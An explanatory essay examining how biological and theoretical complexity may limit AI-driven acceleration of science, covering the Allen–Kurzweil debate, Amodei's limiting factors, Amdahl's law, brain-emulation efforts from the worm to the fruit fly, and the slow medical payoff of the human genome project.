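# Biological and theoretical complexity as limits on the speed of AI-driven progress

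## The argument that complexity slows progress

Part of scientific research is thinking: reading earlier work, forming a hypothesis, planning an experiment and interpreting the results. The rest is physical work and waiting while cells grow, instruments collect data and patients get better or worse. AI systems already do a growing share of the thinking. If they could do most of it, how much faster would science go?

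Some people expect AI to fit decades of progress into a few years. Others think that living systems and some theoretical problems are complex in ways that more intelligence cannot quickly overcome, so a huge increase in thinking would bring only a modest increase in results. The dispute is older than today's AI. In one well-known round in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review.

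### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

Allen and Greaves were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would overtake human intelligence and change would become too fast for people to foresee. Kurzweil argued that computer chips and similar technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself rises, a pattern he called the law of accelerating returns. He concluded that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he was writing. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) set this claim beside Allen and Greaves's answer.

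Allen and Greaves first argued that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. It extrapolates from past rates, which may not continue. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints long passages from both sides, then gives their argument that human-level AI needs better software as well, because faster hardware only runs today's software faster. Writing that software would first require a scientific understanding of how human thought works, which researchers had barely begun to develop. Allen and Greaves argued that reaching this understanding by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in brain science.

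Allen and Greaves did not expect that acceleration. They argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the harder it becomes to understand, which slows progress. They called this the complexity brake (central passage quoted in Arnold Kling, *The Complexity Brake*). Each new layer of detail requires more specialised knowledge and bigger theories. Their main example was the brain. A computer chip has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, so anyone who understands one understands a great many. In the brain, they wrote, evolution and the environment have refined every circuit individually, and scientists find more variation the more closely they look.

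*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, describes two ways engineers might avoid having to understand the brain first. They could duplicate a brain from scans or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought neither would work by 2045. They argued against duplication by comparing the brain to a bird, in a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the simulation also has to capture how the parts work together. They doubted that engineers could build an equivalent from scratch by then because they thought complexity slows AI research too.

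They conceded that the growth in complexity must end some day, because a brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys physical laws, and that powerful new theories could speed up progress. Their claim was about pace, but they offered very little measurement to support it. AI Impacts objects that without comparable measures of how far brain science has to go and how fast it is moving, calling progress "slow" and the goal "far" does not rule out any particular date.

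Rising difficulty does not necessarily slow progress. Suppose each new layer of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before. Progress slows if the amount of research stays constant, holds steady if research doubles with each layer, and speeds up if research grows faster than that. Even if complexity does make each advance harder, its effect on the pace of progress depends on how much research is done, which AI could change a great deal.

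Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was playing on. He compared the "law" to the laws of thermodynamics, since the behaviour of a whole gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He wrote that individual technologies do reach their limits, as vacuum tubes did, but that researchers then look for the next one.

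Kurzweil's more interesting argument was that most of the brain's structure must repeat. If every circuit were unique, he reasoned, the brain's design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to specify. But the design has to fit in the genome. In an earlier dispute he had put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, down from 800 million, as Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) reports. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, or two million for every byte of design. Kurzweil estimated that the cortex contains around a billion pattern-recognising units built on similar lines. A useful model would need to capture how each type of neuron works and how the modules connect, but not copy every part.

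This is a good argument against the claim that every circuit has its own design, but a weaker argument that the brain is easy to understand, because a short set of instructions can produce very complicated results. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, and people still study the games. Kurzweil granted that the path from genome to brain is not straightforward and that experience adds a significant amount of information. According to Skepticblog, he and his critic in the 2010 dispute, the biologist PZ Myers, agreed that nobody could reverse engineer the brain from the genome alone.

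In a different reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) disputed the premise that understanding has to come first, pointing out that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. This seems to be the more damaging objection. If people can build a working model before they have a theory, slow progress in understanding does not necessarily slow building, and AI later advanced largely without a theory of the brain.

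Kling thought complexity slowed progress in understanding not just the brain but also cancer, any disease with both genetic and environmental causes, and macroeconomics. Some of his readers were less sure that theories always grow more complex. One commenter said the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there.

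### Amodei's five limits on intelligence

Thirteen years after that exchange, in October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumed that very capable AI would arrive and asked instead what would still hold science back. By "powerful AI" he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejected both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

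Amodei's framework comes from economics. Once an air force runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good, so the marginal return to pilots falls. Amodei proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He named five limiting factors.

One of the five limits is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. Another is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, he wrote, but too few measurements from accelerators to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better. A third is intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic or inherently unpredictable, and he wrote that even a very powerful AI could predict them only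 slightly further ahead than people can now. Human constraints include laws on clinical trials, habits, and the behaviour of governments. Physical laws are the most rigid of the five. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computation uses a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

Amodei thought these limits would hold AI back heavily at first, but that AI would gradually find ways around them, except where physical law forbids it. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace*, thought even this was too cautious. The commenter asked how anyone could be confident that a bottleneck has no way around it when AI would apply many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has spent on any topic.

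In October 2024, Amodei guessed that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it first exists. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. The forecast depends on his estimate that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. He gave the gene-editing method CRISPR as an example.

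Amodei argued that more intelligence would produce more of these discoveries. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy searching. Many also came late. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. He also thought most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once. But he considered 100 years of progress in a single year very unlikely, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them, which deduction cannot replace.

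The evidence is only suggestive. A 25-year wait can mean that nobody had the idea, or that something else was missing, such as the data in which someone might have noticed it. A list of successes also leaves out the equally clever projects that failed. Amodei called his predictions guesses, and he acknowledged in the essay that he has an interest in the subject as the head of an AI company. Niko McCarty, a writer on biology, shared Amodei's hope but thought he had mostly passed over the laboratory tools needed to fulfill it. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* argued that many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical rather than computational, and that AI could not reach its full potential in biology until better experiments supplied better data.

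### Four things "complexity" can mean

Allen and Greaves worried about the brain's endless variety. Amodei's definition of intrinsic complexity mentions chaos, but his biological example is the interconnected chemistry of human metabolism. These are different problems, and people on both sides of the argument tend to switch between them without saying so. At least four meanings of "complexity" are worth distinguishing.

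**Many interacting parts.** Physics made much of its progress by isolating systems from outside interference and finding the few causes that matter, as Ellis explains in *Physics and the real world*, but no real biological system is truly isolated. In 1947, the scientist Warren Weaver called this difficulty "organized complexity". Pendergrass, in *Chaos in the air*, describes it as the case where nothing can be ignored, so the usual trick of dropping unimportant terms fails. McCarty gives the example of mice in which researchers deleted the gene for Akt1, a major signalling protein. About 40% died as newborns, while the other 60% survived and looked entirely normal. Other proteins can often fill in for a missing one, so knowing what a protein does is a poor guide to what happens without it. The astronomer Martin Rees, in Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its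 limits*, reckons that only about 1% of scientists are particle physicists or cosmologists, and that the other 99% are held up by the complexity of their subject, not by gaps in basic physics.

Strictly speaking, the complexity brake applies when human theories of a system keep getting longer and more specialised over time. A system with many parts does not always need a long theory. A gas, for example, has a great many parts but a short theory. Where theories do keep growing, part of the difficulty may come from human limits, because no scientist can master ten specialities in one career, though an AI system might.

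Some problems are computationally hard, meaning that the number of steps needed to solve them grows exponentially with their size. If each added element doubles the cases a search must check, ten elements give about a thousand cases and fifty give about a quadrillion. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more elements in the same time. A cleverer method might avoid the search, and an approximate answer is enough for many purposes, so a problem proven hard in general may still be manageable in practice.

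The writer Ramez Naam used this idea to argue against expecting rapid progress in AI, in a passage quoted by the essayist Gwern. Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, since the square root of 2 is about 1.4, or 70% of 2. This result is odd because the less intelligent team had already built the AI, so the AI, given as much time, should be able to build at least its equal.

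**Chaos.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every *T* days, a starting error *e* reaches the largest tolerable error *E* after *T* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. If they double daily, halving the starting error extends the useful forecast by one day, and making it a thousand times smaller extends it by about ten. This is the firmest of the four limits, because no amount of reasoning can recover a detail that nobody measured. But it restricts only the prediction of exact future states. Averages may still be predictable, and a doctor can treat an infection without predicting the path of every molecule.

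The case for a strict limit is therefore strong for chaos but does not extend to the other kinds of complexity. Amodei's footnote on chaotic systems is correct, but it gives no reason to think that metabolism is beyond an AI with enough measurements.

### Bottlenecks of data, experiment and theory

A bottleneck is the step that limits the speed of the whole process, so speeding up other steps helps little. Asking which of three things is in short supply can help identify the bottleneck in research.

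Researchers face a data bottleneck when they lack the observations that would decide a question. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.

An experiment bottleneck occurs when researchers know which observation they want but have to wait for it or cannot afford it. Almost all experiments in molecular biology involve copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells. McCarty estimates that this takes up to a week of work, because it involves several steps that each take between a few hours and a day. A better hypothesis does not make the cells grow faster, although it may save researchers a wasted week.

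In a theory bottleneck, the observations exist but nobody can make sense of them. McCarty says the ability to read DNA has outstripped the ability to understand it. Biologists can read the 3.2 billion letters of the human genome cheaply, but they often cannot say which gene to edit to make a cell do what they want.

More intelligence should help most with theory, but it is hard to tell whether theory or data is the bottleneck. Biologists still do not know what hundreds of the roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes in the bacterium *E. coli* do, even though no microbe has been studied more. That looks like a failure of theory, but McCarty also notes that current instruments measure only a tiny fraction of a cell's molecules at a time, and mostly as still snapshots, so even a brilliant theorist would be short of data.

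### How fixed time limits the gain

Whatever the bottleneck is, it limits how much speeding up everything else can help. This argument comes from computer design. In a short paper, Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, considered how much a computer would gain from many processors working side by side. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in typical programs went on managing data, and that this work had to happen in sequence. Designers might halve that share but would probably not cut it to a third. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit the gain to five to seven times, however many processors the computer had.

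The same reasoning applies to a research project. Divide its length into compressible time *C*, which AI can shorten, and fixed time *F*, which no added intelligence shortens, such as the months a disease takes to progress. Call the number of times faster AI makes the compressible part the acceleration factor, *a*. Then:

new time = *C* / *a* + *F*

The overall speedup is the old time divided by the new time. If *f* is the fixed share of the original project, so that *f* = *F* / (*C* + *F*), then:

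speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) / *a* + *f*)

As *a* grows, the term (1 − *f*) / *a* shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches a limit of 1 / *f*. If one year of a ten-year project is fixed, *f* is 0.1 and the limit is tenfold. With an acceleration factor of 10, the other nine years shrink to 0.9 and the project takes 1.9 years. With a factor of 100, it takes 1.09 years, and no factor can bring it below one year.

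| Acceleration factor | Speedup if 1% is fixed | Speedup if 10% is fixed | Speedup if 50% is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

The rule is now a standard starting point for estimates of this kind. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) apply it to biomedical projects in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*

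Amodei's forecast that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 implies a tenfold speedup. If biology were one long project, and AI made part of it 100 times faster, the part AI couldn't speed up could take no more than about 9% of the original time. If AI made its part only 10 times faster, it would have to speed up the whole project. These conditions would be hard to meet because so much of the time in biology is spent waiting for things to grow.

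The rule is easiest to misuse when biology is treated as one long project, because it limits how soon a given project can finish, not how many can run at once. If AI let laboratories run ten times as many one-year experiments side by side, each would still take a year, but the field would learn up to ten times as much in that year, provided that the experiments did not depend on one another's results and that someone paid for the equipment. AI could also reduce the number of failed attempts, which would save fixed time as well as thinking time. Amodei's forecast depends on both effects, and therefore heavily on his claim that most major discoveries are independent.

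It is also hard to decide which limits are fixed. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, but researchers can get around that limit by switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles in 9.4 minutes. Drug researchers studying a slow disease can measure a proxy, a quick test that stands in for the outcome they care about. This saves years if the proxy is a good guide, but a poor one wastes them. Amdahl wrote in 1967 that computer designers would not have left bottlenecks in place if they were easy to overcome, but he also noted that designers had overcome each earlier one.

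## Simulating a brain

The brain was Allen and Greaves's main example of a system too complex to understand quickly. When they wrote in 2011, one neuroscientist had already promised to build a working human brain in a computer within the decade.

### From Blue Brain to the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain project in 2005. His team began with a rat's cortical column, a small cylinder of brain tissue containing thousands of neurons. In *Out of the Blue*, Lehrer (2008) reported Markram's view that the simulated column already ran and that "now we just have to scale it up". In July 2009, Markram told a conference in Oxford that an artificial human brain was possible and "we can do it in 10 years" (Fildes, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*).

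Four months later an IBM researcher, Dharmendra Modha, announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, and the work won a major computing prize. Markram attacked the claim in an open letter to IBM, and Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* recounts the quarrel. A program can have as many units as a cat has neurons and still behave nothing like a cat's brain, and the field had no agreed test to settle the dispute. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey of the subject, reports that the field still had no such test sixteen years later.

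Markram's idea became the Human Brain Project, which the European Union chose as one of two flagship research programmes in 2013. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. About 500 scientists took part. They worked at 155 institutions in 19 countries, according to the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*.

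In 2014, soon after the project began, Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of its research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought, memory and perception. Eighteen laboratories left. More than 150 scientists told the European Commission in a signed letter that the project was badly run and had partly lost its scientific direction. A panel of outside experts recommended clearer goals and a return to cognitive research, and in February 2015 the project's board replaced the executive committee.

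After that, the project focused on building tools for other scientists. It built six computing platforms and later joined them into EBRAINS, a shared collection of brain data and simulation software. Its researchers made a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions and found six regions of the prefrontal cortex that nobody had described before. They also mapped part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, with about 5 million model neurons. A clinical trial called EPINOV recruited 356 people with epilepsy to test whether a computer model fitted to each patient's brain scans helps surgeons find where seizures start.

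Nobody claims that the project simulated a human brain, but opinions of its work differ. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told *Scientific American*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes a 2024 review that praised the atlases, the simulation platforms and the work on brain-inspired computing.

That failure is weak evidence for the complexity brake, because bad management and scattered funding could explain much of it. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubted that the project would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". But even a better-managed project would not have simulated a human brain by 2023, because researchers could not yet simulate a far smaller one.

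### The worm's wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986, after fifteen years of work, John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough for the job, so they traced each neuron through printed microscope images with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly between cells.

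Forty years later nobody has a simulation that predicts everything the worm does. A very simple model of a neuron shows what is missing:

*τᵢ* × d*Vᵢ*/d*t* = −*Vᵢ* + Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* × *sⱼ*

Here *Vᵢ* is the voltage of neuron *i* relative to its resting level, and *τᵢ* sets how quickly that voltage fades. Each neuron *j* sends a signal *sⱼ*, and *wᵢⱼ* is the effect of that signal on neuron *i*, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. A connectome supplies only the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, not *wᵢⱼ* or *τᵢ*, and the equation has no term for chemicals that drift between neurons not joined by a synapse. Filling each gap requires its own kind of experiment, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe biologists' progress on them.

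Researchers measure connection strengths by perturbation, which means deliberately changing one cell. They switch on a single neuron with light and watch the others using a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues did this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring diagram, because many travelled outside the synapses.

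Those stray signals come largely from neuropeptides, small proteins that can change how a neuron behaves for seconds or hours. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them. Biologists have tested peptides against receptors in the laboratory and identified 461 pairs that interact. Watching a peptide act inside a living worm would require a fluorescent sensor for that peptide, and very few such sensors exist. No simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

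The standard way to measure a neuron's own dynamics is the patch clamp, which records the cell's current or voltage through a fine glass electrode pressed against it. The method is precise to a millisecond, but in the worm it requires immobilising the animal and cutting through its tough outer layer to reach one cell, or at most a few. Proteins whose brightness changes with voltage can cover more cells in a moving worm, but their signals are weak.

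Because so many numbers are missing, modellers have had to guess. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, borrowed the properties of many ion channels, the pores that carry current into and out of cells, from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl but cannot react to what it touches, because signals pass only from the nervous system to the body. In BAAIWorm (2024), a Chinese model, signals also pass from the body back to the nervous system, and the simulated worm zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. The model covers 136 of the neurons, and its builders checked five of them against patch-clamp recordings.

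Quilee Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings of brain activity from 284 worms, without modeling the underlying biology. The networks predicted brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. In the type of network that improved fastest with data, the error fell by a factor of about 1.57 each time the data doubled. By extrapolation, predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

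At 16 minutes per worm, the length used in one large study, one microscope could record 8,400 worms in about 2,240 hours, or 280 eight-hour days. The extrapolation may fail, and predicting two minutes of activity is far from simulating a complete worm. Still, part of the delay seems to come from how little anyone has spent on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. In 2021, Stephen Larson, who long led OpenWorm, called for a single institute to gather the worm data, since no one laboratory has all the skills needed, but no such institute exists yet.

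### Faster maps of the fly and the mouse

Mapping brains has progressed much faster than modelling them. Researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In 2018, a team traced 120 neurons in images of a whole fly brain, and each neuron took 11.2 hours of human work. AI tracing cut that about 35-fold, to about 19 minutes of proofreading.

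In October 2024, FlyWire, an international consortium, published a whole-brain map of a female fruit fly with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The map took 33 person-years, compared with the nearly 800 it would have taken at the 2018 rate.

| Map | Published | Neurons | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | A 15-year project |
| Fly, about half the central brain | 2020 | Over 22,000 | 50 to 100 person-years |
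| Female fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 33 person-years |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of cortex | 2025 | About 120,000 | Proofreading continues |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 | 44 person-years |

The male fly map, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date, adds the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a sensational Chinese news story, reports that the map took 44 person-years of work. If that figure is right, the human work per neuron was about the same as for the female fly, so proofreading still takes substantial labor.

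The mouse map covers a piece of visual cortex that makes up about 0.2% of the brain. Before slicing the tissue, the MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons in the living animal, so the dataset is one of the very few to show structure and activity in the same brain. Software found 523 million synapses, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The data for a whole mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and imaging it in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes.

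Money can buy more microscopes to map a brain's wiring, and a dead brain preserved in resin can be imaged slowly. Recording the activity of a living brain is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues find that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once while distinguishing each cell. Larval zebrafish, which are transparent, come closest at about 80%, but at roughly one reading per second, which is too slow to catch individual nerve impulses. In the fly, air-filled breathing tubes scatter the light used for imaging. In mammals, physical constraints may rule out whole-brain recording for the foreseeable future. AI-assisted tracing has therefore moved the bottleneck from mapping the wiring to measuring what it does.

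### What models of the fly predict

A wiring diagram has proved more useful for simulating the fly than the worm's history would suggest. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of about 127,000 fly neurons, all with identical properties. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses, made it positive or negative according to the transmitter the sending neuron probably uses, and multiplied every connection by the same constant, which was the only number they had to fit. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

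They then used the model to predict which neurons respond to tastes or to touch on the antennae, which ones a fly needs for feeding or grooming, and which ones trigger those actions. In comparisons with real flies, 149 of 164 predictions (91%) were correct, even though the model had only one fitted number. The score covers two well-studied circuits, and the model leaves out hunger, learning and activity at rest. Shiu is also a co-author of the survey that reports the score.

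Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Its circuits repeat in columns, so they reconstructed a small region, copied the pattern across 721 columns, and trained the resulting network of about 45,000 neurons to estimate movement in film clips. The model reproduced known properties of the fly's motion-detecting cells. When they altered the wiring or mixed up which connections excite and which inhibit, the model matched the real cells much less closely.

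The number of neurons in a brain is a poor guide to how hard it is to model. Simulations of a fly with 140,000 neurons give better results than simulations of a worm with 302. Most worm neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of impulses, and the worm relies heavily on chemical signals outside its synapses, so its wiring diagram omits more of the information a model needs. Fly researchers also have excellent genetic tools for switching single cell types on and off.

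A model that makes good predictions about two circuits is still far from an emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues define as a model that behaves like the original because it has the same internal causes. In March 2026 the head of Eon Systems, a start-up, announced "We've uploaded a fruit fly" alongside a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes much more modest claims. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory signals to Shiu's brain model and reads the activity of a few neurons that run from the brain to the body. It turns that activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom", using rules that the team partly chose by hand. Separate software moves the legs by imitating the walk of real flies. The team took this software, with slight changes, from NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body built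 by other researchers.

The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the simulated fly brain (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) and the video would look much the same. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem experimentally in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly's body and trained a neural network to translate between them, and the hybrid walked like a fly. Realistic movement is therefore almost no evidence that the simulated brain is right.

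Checking the activity inside the model is harder, and one group has begun to do it with the fly's nerve cord. At a neuroscience meeting in November 2026, researchers from the Janelia campus in Virginia presented a model that links the nerve-cord map to each of the fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reports that when the researchers prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry steering signals from the brain showed patterns like those in live flies. A full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome is still an open research problem, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.

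### Allen and Greaves's two predictions

Allen and Greaves predicted that brain science would not speed up enough to explain human thought by 2045. There are nineteen years to go, but so far they look right. Markram's deadline for simulating a human brain passed in 2019, and neuroscientists cannot yet fully predict the behavior of a worm.

Allen and Greaves's explanation has held up less well than their forecast. Findings in the worm fit it, since closer study uncovered a second network, based on peptides, and showed that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. But they also thought evolution had refined each circuit individually, which fits the fly models badly. Shiu's model worked with identical neurons and Lappalainen's with one pattern copied 721 times, which is closer to the repetition Kurzweil expected. Some parts of brain science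 have also moved quickly, with the cost of mapping a neuron falling from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Understanding has lagged behind the measurements, but because the field is small, it is hard to say how much of that lag is due to complexity.

They also wrongly predicted that AI would have to wait for brain science, because they expected building human-level software from scratch to be too slow. Engineers instead trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and the networks learned to write, program and reason without anyone first working out how people do it. An amateur has since used one such network to experiment with a brain map. In September 2026, two days after the male fly map came out, a graduate student named Evan Smith used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to connect the map to a virtual fly in the game Minecraft, as 新智元 reports.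 Cannon had said in 2011 that understanding the brain was unnecessary, but he had in mind scanning a brain and running the copy, an approach that stalled with the worm.

Allen and Greaves were responding to a forecast of a singularity in 2045, and they accepted that one "might one day occur", so rapid progress in AI by 2026 does not refute their conclusion about the date. This defence is fair but weak, because their main reason for expecting a long wait no longer holds.

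AI developers did not have to simulate a brain, because they wanted a machine that does what a brain does and could use any mechanism that worked. Neurologists have to treat the patient's own brain, so its complexity could continue to slow medical progress however capable AI becomes. Even so, doctors may not need a complete understanding of it. The models in the EPINOV trial are crude compared with a real brain, but they will be useful if they show surgeons where to cut.

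## The human genome and the cures expected from it

Markram's team lacked most of the measurements it needed to simulate a brain, but the Human Genome Project got the data it sought. Its scientists began in 1990, aiming to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA by 2005, and they finished early. Many people expected cures from the sequence, but these have come slowly or, in some cases, not at all.

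### The promises of June 2000

On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome. Francis Collins, who led the public project, and Craig Venter, whose company Celera had produced a rival draft, stood beside him. Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Venter saw at least "the potential to reduce the number of cancer deaths to zero" within his listeners' lifetimes. Both remarks are in the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000). More than 600,000 Americans a year still die of cancer. The age-adjusted cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, but largely because fewer people smoke.

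Clinton gave no dates, but Collins made six predictions for 2010. He reprinted and graded them in *Has the revolution arrived?* (Collins, 2010).

| Prediction for 2010 | In 2010 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | True | Routine in a growing range of specialties |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of them | True | Still true |
| Many primary-care doctors begin to practise genetic medicine | Doubtful | Many doctors remain unsure how to read the results |
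| Genetic testing of embryos is widely available and fiercely debated | True | Companies now also sell risk scores for common diseases |
| A US ban on genetic discrimination | True from 2008, for health insurance and jobs | Life insurance remains outside the ban |
| Unequal access to genetic medicine | True | Still true |

Collins thought it fair to call all six predictions true, with caveats. His verdict on the primary care prediction looks too generous, since he wrote in the same article that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". When the trade magazine GEN asked specialists about his forecasts in 2021, one reported that the United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors and that some surgeons were removing both breasts from women whose gene variants had no known significance.

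None of the six predictions was of a cure, which helps explain why they were so accurate. Collins's predictions for 2020 were bolder. *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, which he wrote with McKusick and Jegalian, predicted gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness, and routine tests of how a patient's genes affect the response to many drugs. Such tests were still rare in 2021, according to GEN, although doctors chose many cancer treatments based on the tumour's mutations. The most successful new diabetes drugs, the GLP-1 class, came from research on gut hormones that began before the genome project.

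Collins also expected successful gene therapies by 2010, but US regulators did not approve the first one for an inherited disease until 2017, seven years later. He expected sequencing a genome to cost under $1,000 by 2030, and the sequencing company Illumina announced the $1,000 genome in 2014, sixteen years early.

By the tenth anniversary, the disappointment was public. Wade (2010), in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, wrote that the search for the genetic causes of common illnesses was "almost back to square one". Collins and colleagues had written that researchers expected "five to ten" genes, perhaps more, to be involved in diabetes. Geneticists have now linked more than 600 regions of the genome to type 2 diabetes.

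### The missing heritability

To see how the early estimates could be so wrong, it helps to know what geneticists were trying to explain. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, across a population, that comes from genetic differences. In its usual "narrow" sense it counts only effects that add up:

*h*² = *V*ₐ / *V*ₚ

Here *V*ₚ is the variance of the trait and *V*ₐ is the part due to additive genetic effects. Researchers traditionally estimate heritability by comparing relatives. Identical twins share all of this genetic variation and fraternal twins about half. If the heights of identical twins correlated at 0.9 and those of fraternal twins at 0.5, the heritability would be twice the difference, or 80%. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings. A heritable condition can still be easy to treat, as short sight is with glasses, even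 though it is highly heritable.

Heritability does not identify any genes, so geneticists look for them with a genome-wide association study, or GWAS. They read the DNA of thousands of people at several hundred thousand to more than a million variants (places where people's DNA differs by a letter) and test each variant for a link with the trait. In a million tests, about 50,000 variants would pass the usual one-in-twenty standard by chance. Geneticists therefore accept a link only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests.

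This strict standard makes weak effects very expensive to find. For a trait such as height, a study has about an even chance of detecting a variant when:

number of people ≈ 30 / share of variation due to the variant

Finding a genetic variant that accounts for 0.1% of the variation in a trait requires studying about 30,000 people, and finding one that accounts for 0.001% requires 3 million. This share is proportional to the square of the variant's effect, so a variant with a tenth of the effect requires a hundred times as many people.

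The first studies found hundreds of variants, but together these explained very little of the heritability. Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009) reported in *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* that height has a heritability of about 80%, yet the 40 regions then linked to it accounted for only 5% of the variation. For type 2 diabetes, 18 regions accounted for 6% of the heritability. Macular degeneration, an eye disease, was an exception, with five regions accounting for half. The missing heritability might lie in many more variants of tiny effect, in rare variants that the tests did not detect, or in interactions between genes. The heritability estimates from family studies may also have been too high.

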